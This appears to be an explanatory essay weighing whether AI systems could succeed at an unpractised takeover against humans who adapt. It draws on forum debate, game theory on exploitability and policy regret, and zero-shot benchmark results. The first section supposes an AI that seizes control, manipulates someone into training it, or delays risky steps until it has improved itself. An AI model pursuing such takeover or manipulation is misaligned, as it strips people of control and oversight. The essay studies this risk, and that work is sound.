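# Can AI systems succeed unpractised against opponents who adapt, as they do on static tasks?

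## The question and the argument behind it

A language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on language models. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands on a computer, search the web, edit files or send messages. The model writes out an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it.

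Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems can be compared on the same tasks. Agents now complete many tasks zero-shot, meaning without earlier training, examples or attempts on that particular task. An agent working zero-shot can still read the instructions and, if one approach fails during the attempt, try another.

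Some of these tasks are also composite, meaning they require several known skills in a combination the system has not met before. Suppose an agent can read accounts, write a short program and draft a polite letter, but has never had to find a billing error in an unfamiliar company's records, write a program to correct it and explain the correction to an angry customer. If it completes the whole job on its first attempt, it has done a composite task zero-shot.

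Part of the debate over the risks of AI concerns takeover, in which an AI system or a group of them seizes control from people who do not want to give it up. A takeover would be made up of a great many smaller tasks, and an AI could hardly rehearse it. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much this lack of practice would lower its chances of success.

### The no-practice objection

Sceptics argue that an AI would be clumsy at takeover, however skilled it was at the things it had practised. They reason that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, adjusts a large network of artificial neurons a little at a time and needs a great many trials to become good at anything. An AI would get few or no trials at takeover, because a failed attempt would warn people and they would act on the warning.

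No single author states this no-practice objection whole. Its parts come from several writers, some of whom do not accept the conclusion.

Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, collects the usual figures on how much more data deep learning systems use than humans do, then argues that people read too much into them. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, first imitated roughly 18 years' worth of human games, then played against copies of itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years before it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. A person can become competitive in well under a year. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much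 better in recent years at learning from little data, and suspects that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead.

A program can play 13,300 years of StarCraft because the game, like board games, can be run inside a computer. In *There is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), recalls how self-play, in which a program improves by playing itself, took AI past the best humans at Go and then at chess and shogi. Many people thought an AI that was superhuman at everything would soon follow. Hotz replies that the universe has many orders of magnitude more states than any Go board, and that "superhuman at the universe" may not make practical sense as a goal. He pointed out that self-driving cars still did not work in 2023. That example is now out of date, since Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human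 driver, according to Knoche. But Waymo also trained its software on billions of simulated miles, so its record is compatible with the objection, because the cars learned to drive through a huge amount of practice.

*The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the discussion beneath it come closest to stating the argument in full. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks.) The author grants that narrow AI systems have gone from mediocre to superb within months where they could play against themselves or where huge amounts of machine-readable data already existed. Driving took far longer because freak events happen on the road, and collecting experience of them takes human time. The author expects most of the work of taking over the world to resemble driving more than Go.

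An example from the same discussion is a system that has read every manual on backflips. If it is put in a robot body and asked to do a backflip, it will fall over. The author thinks any takeover plan must contain "backflip steps", things the AI has to do without enough data to have perfected them. There is no training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy. The AI would have to take a chance at each such step, among many unpredictable humans, and it would lose if people discovered the plan before it was ready.

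*The bullseye framework*, by the same author, a computational physicist, gives a reason from the sciences. Solving the Schrödinger equation exactly, even for a few atoms, would take more memory than the universe has atoms. Physicists therefore use approximations, and they learn whether an approximation is good enough by trying it. Other problems can't be solved by calculation because the facts are missing. For example, nobody can reliably work out a person's password on the first guess from a log of their chats, however long they think. The author believes that every plan for world domination contains steps that can't be worked out by thought alone. In this view, an AI could practise those steps by running experiments, but experiments take time, sometimes go wrong, and might expose the AI.

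*The first AGI will be a buggy mess* argues that subjugating humanity would take far more ability than escaping and making an attempt, so the early attempts would fail. It does not rule out that some AI could take over, and it concedes that an AI trained across a huge number of domains would be far more likely to succeed than one trained to solve mathematics problems.

People who worry about AI takeover also describe a first-try problem, but for humans. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* uses "first critical try" for the first point, if one comes, at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Safety measures would then have to work in a situation in which nobody could have tested them. The no-practice objection is that the AI would be facing its first try as well. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage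 succeeds by definition, so the dispute is over whether an unpractised AI would have one.

### The reply from zero-shot success

Some replies to the objection accept that an AI would need practice, but argue that it could get that practice or work around the lack of it. In the discussion under *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, one commenter agrees that an AI would fail its first backflip, but expects the AI to know this. It would therefore choose plans without backflips or manipulate somebody into training it. Another commenter suggests that a patient AI could put off the risky steps until it had improved itself enough to manage them.

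Another answer is that developers will train AI systems in many of the relevant skills anyway. In a comment on *The bullseye framework*, Erich lists abilities that companies would pay for and that a takeover would also use: strategic planning, getting humans to do things, controlling physical systems, cybersecurity, research on new technology, engineering, running large organisations, and communicating with people and other AIs. The post had used Bobby Fischer, a chess champion who believed wild conspiracy theories, to show that someone can be brilliant in one field and foolish in another. Erich argues that taking control over humans has much more in common with running a multinational corporation than chess has with holding true beliefs about conspiracies. A second commenter objected that no human comes close to being the best in all the areas Erich listed, and that AI systems would probably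 specialise too. Erich replied that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in nearly every area at once, which is not how a person improves from one year to the next.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures*, one of the best-known takeover scenarios, also starts from ordinary commercial training. An imaginary company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, in the laboratory, without setting out to train it in conquest. Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to automate research and development, and the scenario ends in AI takeover.

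An AI that has trained on each part of a task still hasn't practised the whole. Someone who has learned to plan, hack and manage staff has not necessarily learned to do all three at once, in secret and under time pressure. The reply needs some reason to think that an AI could combine known skills in a new way and succeed the first time. Defenders of the reply can point to what models already do.

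According to Knoche, a leading language model can use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once, and it adopts a codebase's local conventions within a session. It will also often pick up a new notation from a single example, although learning from an example is not strictly zero-shot.

His explanation is that fast learning depends mostly on what the learner already knows. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and dealing with other people, whereas AlphaStar began its training with almost no background knowledge. He cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed cues that human players rely on, such as ladders that look like ladders, from a simple platform video game. Masking the main visual cues together raised the time people needed to finish from under two minutes to over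 twenty, and many players said they had resorted to memorising moves. Without their background knowledge, people learn more like the machines that need many trials. By the same reasoning, a machine with plenty of background knowledge might need few trials or none.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views Knoche discusses, objected in the comments. He says nobody today can take a generic learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add thirty hours of driving, and get a system that drives as well as a human. If anyone could, it would have been much easier than the approach Waymo took. Knoche agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing, but he also blames the small computers that fit in cars. He gives about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly scaled-up version of an existing learning method could match human drivers after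 about two years of varied real driving.

### The argument and its three premises

The reply, like the objection, has no single author. Erich does not appeal to zero-shot performance, and Knoche's subject is how efficiently machines learn, with takeover nowhere in his examples. Put together, their points make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A takeover would require an AI to do tasks that it had never practised.
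2. Current models succeed zero-shot at novel composite tasks.
3. That success carries over to tasks in which people resist.
4. So lack of practice is no bar to a takeover.

The argument and the objection both accept the first premise. The second is about what models do now, and anyone can check it by giving them new tasks. The conclusion is only about lack of practice. An AI could overcome that and still fail because it had too few resources or because other AI systems blocked it.

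The third premise often goes unstated. A programming interface stays the same while the agent works out how to use it, but a security team that spots an intruder changes the passwords, looks for what else the intruder touched and watches more closely the next night. An agent that is excellent at the first kind of problem may or may not be good at the second, and premise 2 doesn't settle which. Everything that follows concerns premise 3. Opponents differ a good deal in how far they adapt, and how much resistance a takeover would meet is a further question, but the argument requires zero-shot success to hold against somebody who is trying to prevent it.

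### Two kinds of newness

A system can be new to a task or new to an opponent, and evidence about one case is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. "Zero-shot" means that the system has never done the task before. A first encounter is the first contest between two particular sides, before either has seen the other play.

AlphaStar's first game against any given human was a first encounter, but it was far from zero-shot because AlphaStar had 13,300 years of StarCraft experience. The reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent has played a hundred games of chess against the same woman, and she then gives it the rules of a board game she has just invented. When they play the new game, the agent is working zero-shot, but it isn't a first encounter, since she knows how the agent behaves when it is losing and the agent has evidence about her from a hundred games.

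A takeover attempt would be zero-shot under the first premise, but it would be a poor example of a first encounter. Even if the AI and humans had never fought, they would already know a lot about each other. Language models learn from human writing and interact with people constantly. People have access to the AI's "brain" throughout its development, as *The bullseye framework* points out, and can delete it at any time before it rebels.

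## Fixed tasks, fixed opponents and opponents that adapt

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* that ordinary benchmarks test one model at a time against a fixed correct answer. Several kinds of task fall between answering a benchmark question and facing a security team hunting for an intruder.

Suppose somebody builds a robot burglar and sends it to a warehouse. It could face four kinds of difficulty:

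- A fixed task is one whose difficulty does not depend on what the system does, and in which nothing acts against the system. The robot has to open a padlock. The lock may be very hard to open, but it is as hard on the tenth night as on the first.
- A fixed-policy opponent answers the system's moves within a contest but plays by the same rule in every contest. A guard has orders to walk towards any noise, and he does so tonight just as he did last night.
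- A learning opponent changes its way of playing in response to what the system has done. The guard finds a broken window, stops chasing noises and starts watching the windows.
- A prepared opponent has studied this particular system before the contest. The guard has read the robot's manual, or has rehearsed against a copy of it.

In the last three cases the guard is a reactive adversary, who wants the robot to fail and chooses his actions in response to what it does. He can also be both prepared and learning, since preparation depends on what he knew beforehand and learning on whether he changes afterwards. A competent human opponent is usually both.

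### Hard cases

A chess engine that keeps nothing from one game to the next is a fixed-policy opponent, even if its replies are so apt that it seems to be adapting to the person it is playing. A policy, or strategy in game theory, is a complete rule for what to do in every situation, including any random choices. The engine applies the same policy in every game, however long it spends computing each move.

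Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's (2019) program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker, belongs in the same group. It searches for a better strategy during a hand, but they call its strategy fixed because it doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits.

A computer network with automatic alarms is harder to classify. Suppose three wrong passwords lock an account. The intruder's own actions can now make the job harder, so this isn't a fixed task, even if nobody is on duty. The network is a fixed-policy opponent, because the people who set up the lockout wanted intruders to fail and it follows their rule every time. If the alarm only writes a line in a log that nobody reads, the break-in is still a fixed task. If an analyst reads the log and rewrites the rules that evening, the network and the analyst together are a learning opponent. We therefore can't tell much from a report that a test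 network "had alarms" unless we also know what happened when they went off.

The third hard case is a library of frozen programs. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, collected forty-three programs from two tournaments of the early 2000s. In each match, two programs throw rock, paper or scissors 1,000 times, and each can see every earlier throw. Some programs don't use that history, such as one that always throws rock and another that takes its throws from the digits of pi. Many others adapt. Iocaine Powder, which won the first tournament, keeps several predictions about its opponent and plays whichever strategy would have done best so far in the match.

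Iocaine Powder learns from throw to throw and forgets everything when the match ends. It is a learning opponent if the contest is a single throw, but a fixed-policy opponent if the contest is the whole match, because its way of learning never changes. Anyone reporting a result against such a program should say which contest they mean, since a player with enough practice against it can sometimes exploit its fixed way of learning. Lanctot and colleagues trained several learning algorithms against each of the forty-three programs for millions of matches. The best algorithm against each program won by an average of 420 points a match, out of a possible 1,000.

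The same library contains a program called Flatbot3 and another, Antiflatbot, that exploits Flatbot3 as fully as the rules allow. Antiflatbot is in effect a prepared opponent for Flatbot3, but just another fixed rule for the other programs. So the four cases describe the relation between two sides, and the same program can fall under different cases depending on its opponent.

### Best responses and exploitability

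Game theorists can measure how much a strategy could lose to an opponent who knew it completely. The measure is simplest in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other side. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everybody is already playing a best response to the rest, so nobody can gain by switching alone. A two-player zero-sum game may have several equilibria, but they all give the first player the same average payoff, and this is the value of the game. If *u*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average payoff when she plays *x* and her opponent plays *y*, the value is

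$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

In the first expression she has to commit herself to a strategy and the opponent then finds the best response to it. In the second the opponent commits first. It isn't obvious that the two should be equal, and their equality is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Exploitability is how much worse than the value of the game a strategy does against its best response:

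$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v - \min_y u(x,y)$$

If a win at rock-paper-scissors scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0, because the rules treat both players alike. Suppose one player throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Opponent's strategy | How the biased player fares | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper wins 25%, scissors loses 25% | 0 |
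| Always paper | Scissors wins 25%, rock loses 50% | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | Rock wins 50%, paper loses 25% | +0.25 |
| Each throw a third of the time | The average of the rows above | 0 |

The best response is to play paper every time, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25), or 0.25 points a round. Against an opponent who throws all three equally often, the bias doesn't change the average score, so the scores from a million rounds would not reveal it. Against an opponent who plays scissors too often, the bias raises the average score and looks like skill. A good record against fixed-policy opponents therefore puts no limit on how badly a strategy would do against someone who had worked out its weakness.

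By a rough calculation, an opponent would need to watch for about 50 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias, with a 5% risk of mistaking an unbiased player for a biased one. Over 32 rounds, an unbiased player throws rock about 10.7 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The biased player averages 16 rocks, which is two standard deviations more. If the opponent watched for 50 rounds and then played only paper for the rest of a 1,000-round match, she would finish about 240 points ahead.

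She doesn't need to be that sure, however. Paper does as well as any other throw against an unbiased player, so acting on a hunch doesn't lower her average score. One of the forty-three programs plays whatever beats its opponent's most frequent throw. After 30 rounds against this player, who favours rock, it would have about a 90% chance of throwing paper.

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of rounds an opponent needs to detect it, and halves what the opponent can win afterwards. A prepared opponent plays paper from the first round, which in a short contest may be enough to make the biased player lose rather than draw.

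Brown and Sandholm note that a player who leaves equilibrium to exploit an opponent generally becomes exploitable in turn. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who throws only paper loses every round to scissors, and an opponent could pretend to favour rock to induce the player to do this.

Published exploitability figures can't always be compared directly, because papers calculate them differently. Lanctot and colleagues add up the loss over a whole match, so the biased player would score 250. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages over both players, so a pair made up of the biased player and a perfect one would score 0.125 for the same flaw.

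Timbers and colleagues also show that ordinary results can greatly understate how much a program could lose. They used a standard learning method to train a program for 100,000 games of Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. It lost 0.72 a game to a program close to equilibrium, which is bad but not hopeless. A best response would have won about 2.4 a game against it, slightly more than against a player who acted at random.

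Exploitability also does not measure how hard it is to find a strategy that beats the program. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, since each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest training a program to beat the one under test and measuring how much training that takes.

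Such training is relatively easy, because once one side's policy stops changing, the other side is a single learner in an environment that doesn't change. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) tested Solly, their program for a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about the digits that players hold. Solly won 55 per cent of 1,000 two-player hands against OpenAI's o3 model. They then froze Solly and trained a small network against it for a million steps. Solly won only 44 per cent of 1,000 hands against that network. They treat such training as giving a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might find more weaknesses.

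People who can run copies of an AI are in a similar position, because a frozen AI is a fixed-policy opponent that they can practise against as often as they like. But Liar's Poker with three digits a hand is a tiny game, and nobody has computed a best response to a language model with internet access.

### What minimax play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, playing an equilibrium strategy fully protects a player against an opponent who studies her. Such a strategy guarantees the first player at least *v*, the value of the game, on average, whatever her opponent does. This holds even if he has watched her for a thousand rounds or read her program. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Any throw the opponent makes is then as likely to win as to lose, so he gains nothing from knowing her strategy.

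The guarantee holds on average, so a player can still lose on a given night through bad luck. If the rules favour one seat, a guarantee of at least the game's value means at least breaking even only when the players take turns in that seat.

An unbeatable strategy isn't necessarily a winning one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who throws at random breaks even against every program in Lanctot and colleagues' library. Greenberg, which won the second tournament, gained 288 points a match on average by predicting its opponents, and no program in the library beat it by more than about 4. An equilibrium player does better in richer games, where she gains from opponents' blunders without trying to exploit them.

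A player has to find the equilibrium before its guarantee is any use. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, and the programs that play it well approximate an equilibrium through an enormous amount of computation, much of it self-play. Approximations have weaknesses, and strong Go programs have lost to opponents that researchers trained to beat them. An agent that meets a game for the first time could perhaps work out the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, but not of poker. The guarantee therefore does little for a system working zero-shot, because the system mostly won't have the equilibrium strategy.

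With three players, even a perfect equilibrium strategy can lose. In one simple game, three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a pound. When all three toss fair coins, everybody breaks even on average and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them secretly agree to show heads every time, the third, still tossing her coin, is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses a pound a round on average. If she notices and shows heads as well, the other two can switch to a shared secret sequence of heads and tails, and then nothing she does will help.

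With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can fail even if nobody conspires. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which everyone picks a spot on a ring at the same moment and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The equilibria are all the ways of spacing the players evenly, and there are infinitely many. If three players stand on a clock face, one might work out the arrangement 12, 4 and 8 and go to 12, while another works out 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 1. Each has followed a correct equilibrium, but they end up side by side. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

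The same problem arises with only two players when their interests are partly shared. Suppose two hunters can each catch a hare alone, worth 3, or catch a stag together, worth 4 to each. Hunting the stag together is an equilibrium, but a hunter who plays her part in it gets nothing if the other goes for a hare. She can guarantee herself 3 by hunting hares, but then she gives up the stag. Cautious play therefore still guarantees each player a minimum, but that minimum may be well below what they could have had, and to get more they need some shared convention about what to do.

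AI systems can still do well in such games. Brown and Sandholm had no guarantee for six-player poker, but Pluribus beat the professionals. They computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single 64-core server, which they estimated cost about $144. But they had to establish Pluribus's strength by playing, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game a proof about the strategy would have been enough.

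### Adversaries in learning theory

Learning theory studies players who start without an equilibrium strategy and must improve as they play. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) distinguished between types of adversary in a way the field still uses. An online algorithm must answer each request without seeing later ones. A typical example is managing a cache, a small fast memory with room for *K* pages of data. When a program requests a page that isn't in the cache, the algorithm fetches it and must throw another out. Researchers compare the algorithm's performance, here the number of fetches, with that of someone who knew every request in advance. The worst-case ratio, ignoring an additive constant, is the competitive ratio, and lower is better.

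An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm in full but must write out all its requests in advance, while an adaptive adversary chooses each request after seeing the answers so far. This difference matters only when the algorithm uses randomness, because otherwise the oblivious adversary can work out every answer beforehand. For a cache of *K* pages, no deterministic algorithm can achieve a ratio better than *K*, but a randomised one can achieve 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K* against an oblivious adversary. With 100 pages, that is about 5.2 instead of 100.

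Ben-David and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears against the strongest adaptive adversary, which sees every answer and can serve its own requests with full hindsight. If a randomised algorithm can guarantee a given ratio against this adversary, some deterministic algorithm can guarantee the same ratio, so the best guaranteed ratio for the cache is again 100.

An oblivious adversary differs from a fixed task because it has studied the algorithm and chosen the most damaging requests it can, while a fixed task isn't chosen to make the algorithm fail. The oblivious adversary must choose all its requests in advance. Randomness therefore helps, because the adversary can't know which pages the algorithm will remove. An adaptive adversary can see which page the algorithm has just removed and request it next.

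A random player of rock-paper-scissors doesn't have this problem, because a throw leaves nothing behind for the opponent to use. In the cache, however, each answer changes the situation in which the next request arrives. Similarly, a burglar who has broken a window, or an intruder who has created an account on a network, has left something the opponent can use.

### Policy regret

An adaptive adversary also makes it hard to judge whether a player has learned anything. The usual measure is regret, which compares the player's total losses over many rounds with those of the best single action repeated throughout. Arora, Dekel and Tewari argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) that regret loses much of its meaning once the adversary reacts to the player.

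Suppose the robot burglar breaks a window on its first night, and the owner responds by barring every opening, including the skylight, for a year. To compute the usual regret, we take the bars as given and ask whether the robot would have done better by trying the skylight on each later night. It wouldn't have, so the regret is zero, even though the robot lost a year of burglaries by breaking the window.

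Arora and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if the robot had used the skylight from the start, including how the owner would then have behaved. They call the difference policy regret:

$$\text{policy regret} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *X<sub>t</sub>* is the player's action in round *t*, and *f<sub>t</sub>* is the loss in that round, which is between 0 and 1 and may depend on all the player's actions so far. The action *y* is the one that would have been best to play in every round. If policy regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than *T*, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and the player can fairly be said to have learned. If it grows in proportion to *T*, some mistake still adds as much loss in the last round as in the first.

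Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary with unbounded memory. The proof uses only a trap on the first move. If there are three possible actions, the player must open with one of them with probability at least 1/3, and the adversary makes that action the trap. The first round carries no loss. If the player opened with the trap, she loses 1 in every later round whatever she does, and otherwise she loses 0. Her expected loss is at least a third of the number of remaining rounds, while repeating either of the other actions from the start would have led to no loss. The usual regret is still zero, because all three actions carry the same loss within any given round.

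Limiting the adversary's memory makes learning possible again. Suppose its reaction can depend only on the player's current action and her previous *m* actions. She can then repeat one action for a block of rounds and use the average loss to decide what to try next. Her actions before the block can affect her losses only in its first *m* rounds. Longer blocks reduce the effect of those rounds on the average, but give her fewer chances to change her action. With the best block length, policy regret grows in proportion to *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, which is sublinear.

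The guarantee is weak until many rounds have been played. With three actions and an adversary that remembers a single move, the main term of the bound is about 5.7 × *T*<sup>2/3</sup> over *T* rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, that allows an average shortfall of 0.57 a round, where the maximum loss is 1. Over a million rounds, it falls to 0.057. The bound also compares the player only with someone who repeats one action forever. Under a stricter comparison, no efficient method succeeds in some games, even when the adversary's memory is bounded, according to *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022).

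The impossibility theorem proves that for every player there is some adversary that would ruin her, but it does not predict how real opponents will behave. The adversary in the proof punishes one opening at full strength for ever and forgives all others completely, which nobody trying to win would do. Real opponents forget, run out of money and misread what they see, and they can seldom inflict the maximum loss at will. The theorem also applies to every player, human or machine, practised or not, so it gives no reason to think that an AI would do worse than the people resisting it.

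In regret theory, an opponent is impossible to learn against if the player can make a mistake that it can never undo. Arora and colleagues compare the assumption that an opponent has bounded memory to an assumption in earlier work that a learner can recover quickly from its errors. The no-practice objection assumes that people would not let an AI recover from a failed takeover attempt. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how people would behave, which no theorem about regret can establish.

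A method with worst-case guarantees does not always do better against opponents that adapt, either. Mammadli and colleagues built programs that choose which of ten language models will play each round of a game. They set the programs against one another for 300 rounds in a game where two firms decide how much to produce. A simple method that assumes a stable environment scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines profit with the cost of running the models. Two variants designed for shifting conditions scored 66 and 63, and EXP3, a standard algorithm with a proven bound on ordinary regret against adversaries, scored 60.

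This was a single game with partly shared interests and one run per pairing, and the opponents adapted to increase their own payoffs rather than to harm the other player. The bound for EXP3 was also little help over so few rounds, since with ten options it allows a regret of about 220 in 300 rounds.

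## What success on static and cooperative tasks shows

According to premise 2, current models succeed zero-shot at novel composite tasks. To test this, researchers must be sure the task is new to a model whose training text is enormous and usually secret.

### Combining known skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, dealt with this by drawing tasks at random. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"), and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each task they drew *k* skills and one topic, and the model had to write a sensible passage of at most *k* − 1 sentences that used every skill. When the researchers tried the task themselves with four skills, they took more than seven minutes a passage.

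If we round the list down to 100 skills, the number of possible tasks with five skills is

$$\binom{100}{5}\times 100 = 75{,}287{,}520\times 100\approx 7.5\text{ billion}$$

That is too many for a developer to have prepared a model for each one. But a training set can hold more sentences than that, so Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of the combinations would appear in it by chance. They used RedPajama, a public collection of training text with at most about 50 billion sentences. After they removed 17 common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently of each other, a given set of five skills and a topic should appear about 0.0144<sup>5</sup> × 0.0022 × 50 billion times, or roughly 0.07. So the text would contain at most about 7 in 100 of the combinations.

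GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, earned full marks on 12% of these five-skill tasks. Even if it succeeded on every combination that appeared in its training data, more than a third of its successes were on new combinations. With six skills, the expected number of times a combination appeared falls to about 0.001. GPT-4 still earned full marks on 8% of those tasks, so nearly all of these successes were on new combinations.

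Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on. The five-skill argument would fail if the training text was twice RedPajama's size, although the six-skill argument would hold even at fifty times RedPajama's size. Each percentage comes from at most 100 combinations, and a combination counted as a success if the best of three attempts earned full marks. GPT-4 also graded its own work, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. They found no similar evidence for any other model of the time.

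GPT-4 was much worse at another kind of combination. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that it multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. On multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-3, an older model, was trained on about 1.8 million multiplications and became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised, but still failed on bigger ones. Training it on the written-out working gave the same pattern.

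Some partly correct answers came from shortcuts. The last digit of 347 × 529 has to be 3, because 7 × 9 is 63, and a model can learn to get that digit right without learning to multiply the full numbers.

The skills in a Skill-Mix passage mostly don't depend on one another, but each step in long multiplication uses the results of earlier steps, so one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 20-step calculation correctly about 67% of the time and a 100-step calculation about 13% of the time.

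Dziri and colleagues suspected that transformers, the type of network behind these models, might be inherently limited at such problems. Later progress has counted against that suspicion. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Such a proof requires a long chain of correct steps.

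The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that this kind of reasoning works, but only in fields where the model already has plenty of knowledge and developers can check answers exactly. Mathematics meets both conditions. The foundation designed its latest benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, so that knowledge would help as little as possible.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and acts by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how things move. Later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, which makes them composite tasks.

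The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, and an ordinary person would not finish them all. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took (*a*) compared with a middling person among those who completed that level (*h*):

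$$\text{level score}=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A model that takes 100 actions to complete a level scores 1% if the person took 10, so a low score can mean that the model completed the level inefficiently or that it failed. The foundation caps each level's score slightly above 100% and gives later levels more weight.

| Model, and when ARC Prize or its developer reported the score | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
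|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the older parts of a long session, using features the developer built. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the results came from different tests.

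The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapter score matters more for premise 2, because an agent given a long job would keep its reasoning between moves. François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

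ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, run in the adapter at maximum effort, also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter.

ARC Prize keeps the scored games private, so the individual games were new to these models, but the type of game may have been familiar. While testing Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark in the series, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus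 4.8, when tested on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. It worked out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a more unusual way.

Premise 2 is therefore well supported for small, closed worlds, and less secure when the combination is of an unfamiliar kind. But ARC-AGI-3 offers almost no evidence about premise 3. One of its public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which are at most fixed-policy opponents. Given tools for writing code, Astra built a small program to predict where the patrols would go, which was possible because the games are deterministic. Human testers could also restart a level at any time, so a mistake lost them only some moves. No one was playing against them, unlike in the freshly generated card games that other researchers use.

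### New partners

In zero-shot coordination, an agent has to work with a partner it has never trained with, and the two can't agree beforehand on how to act. Unlike an opponent, the partner wants the agent to succeed.

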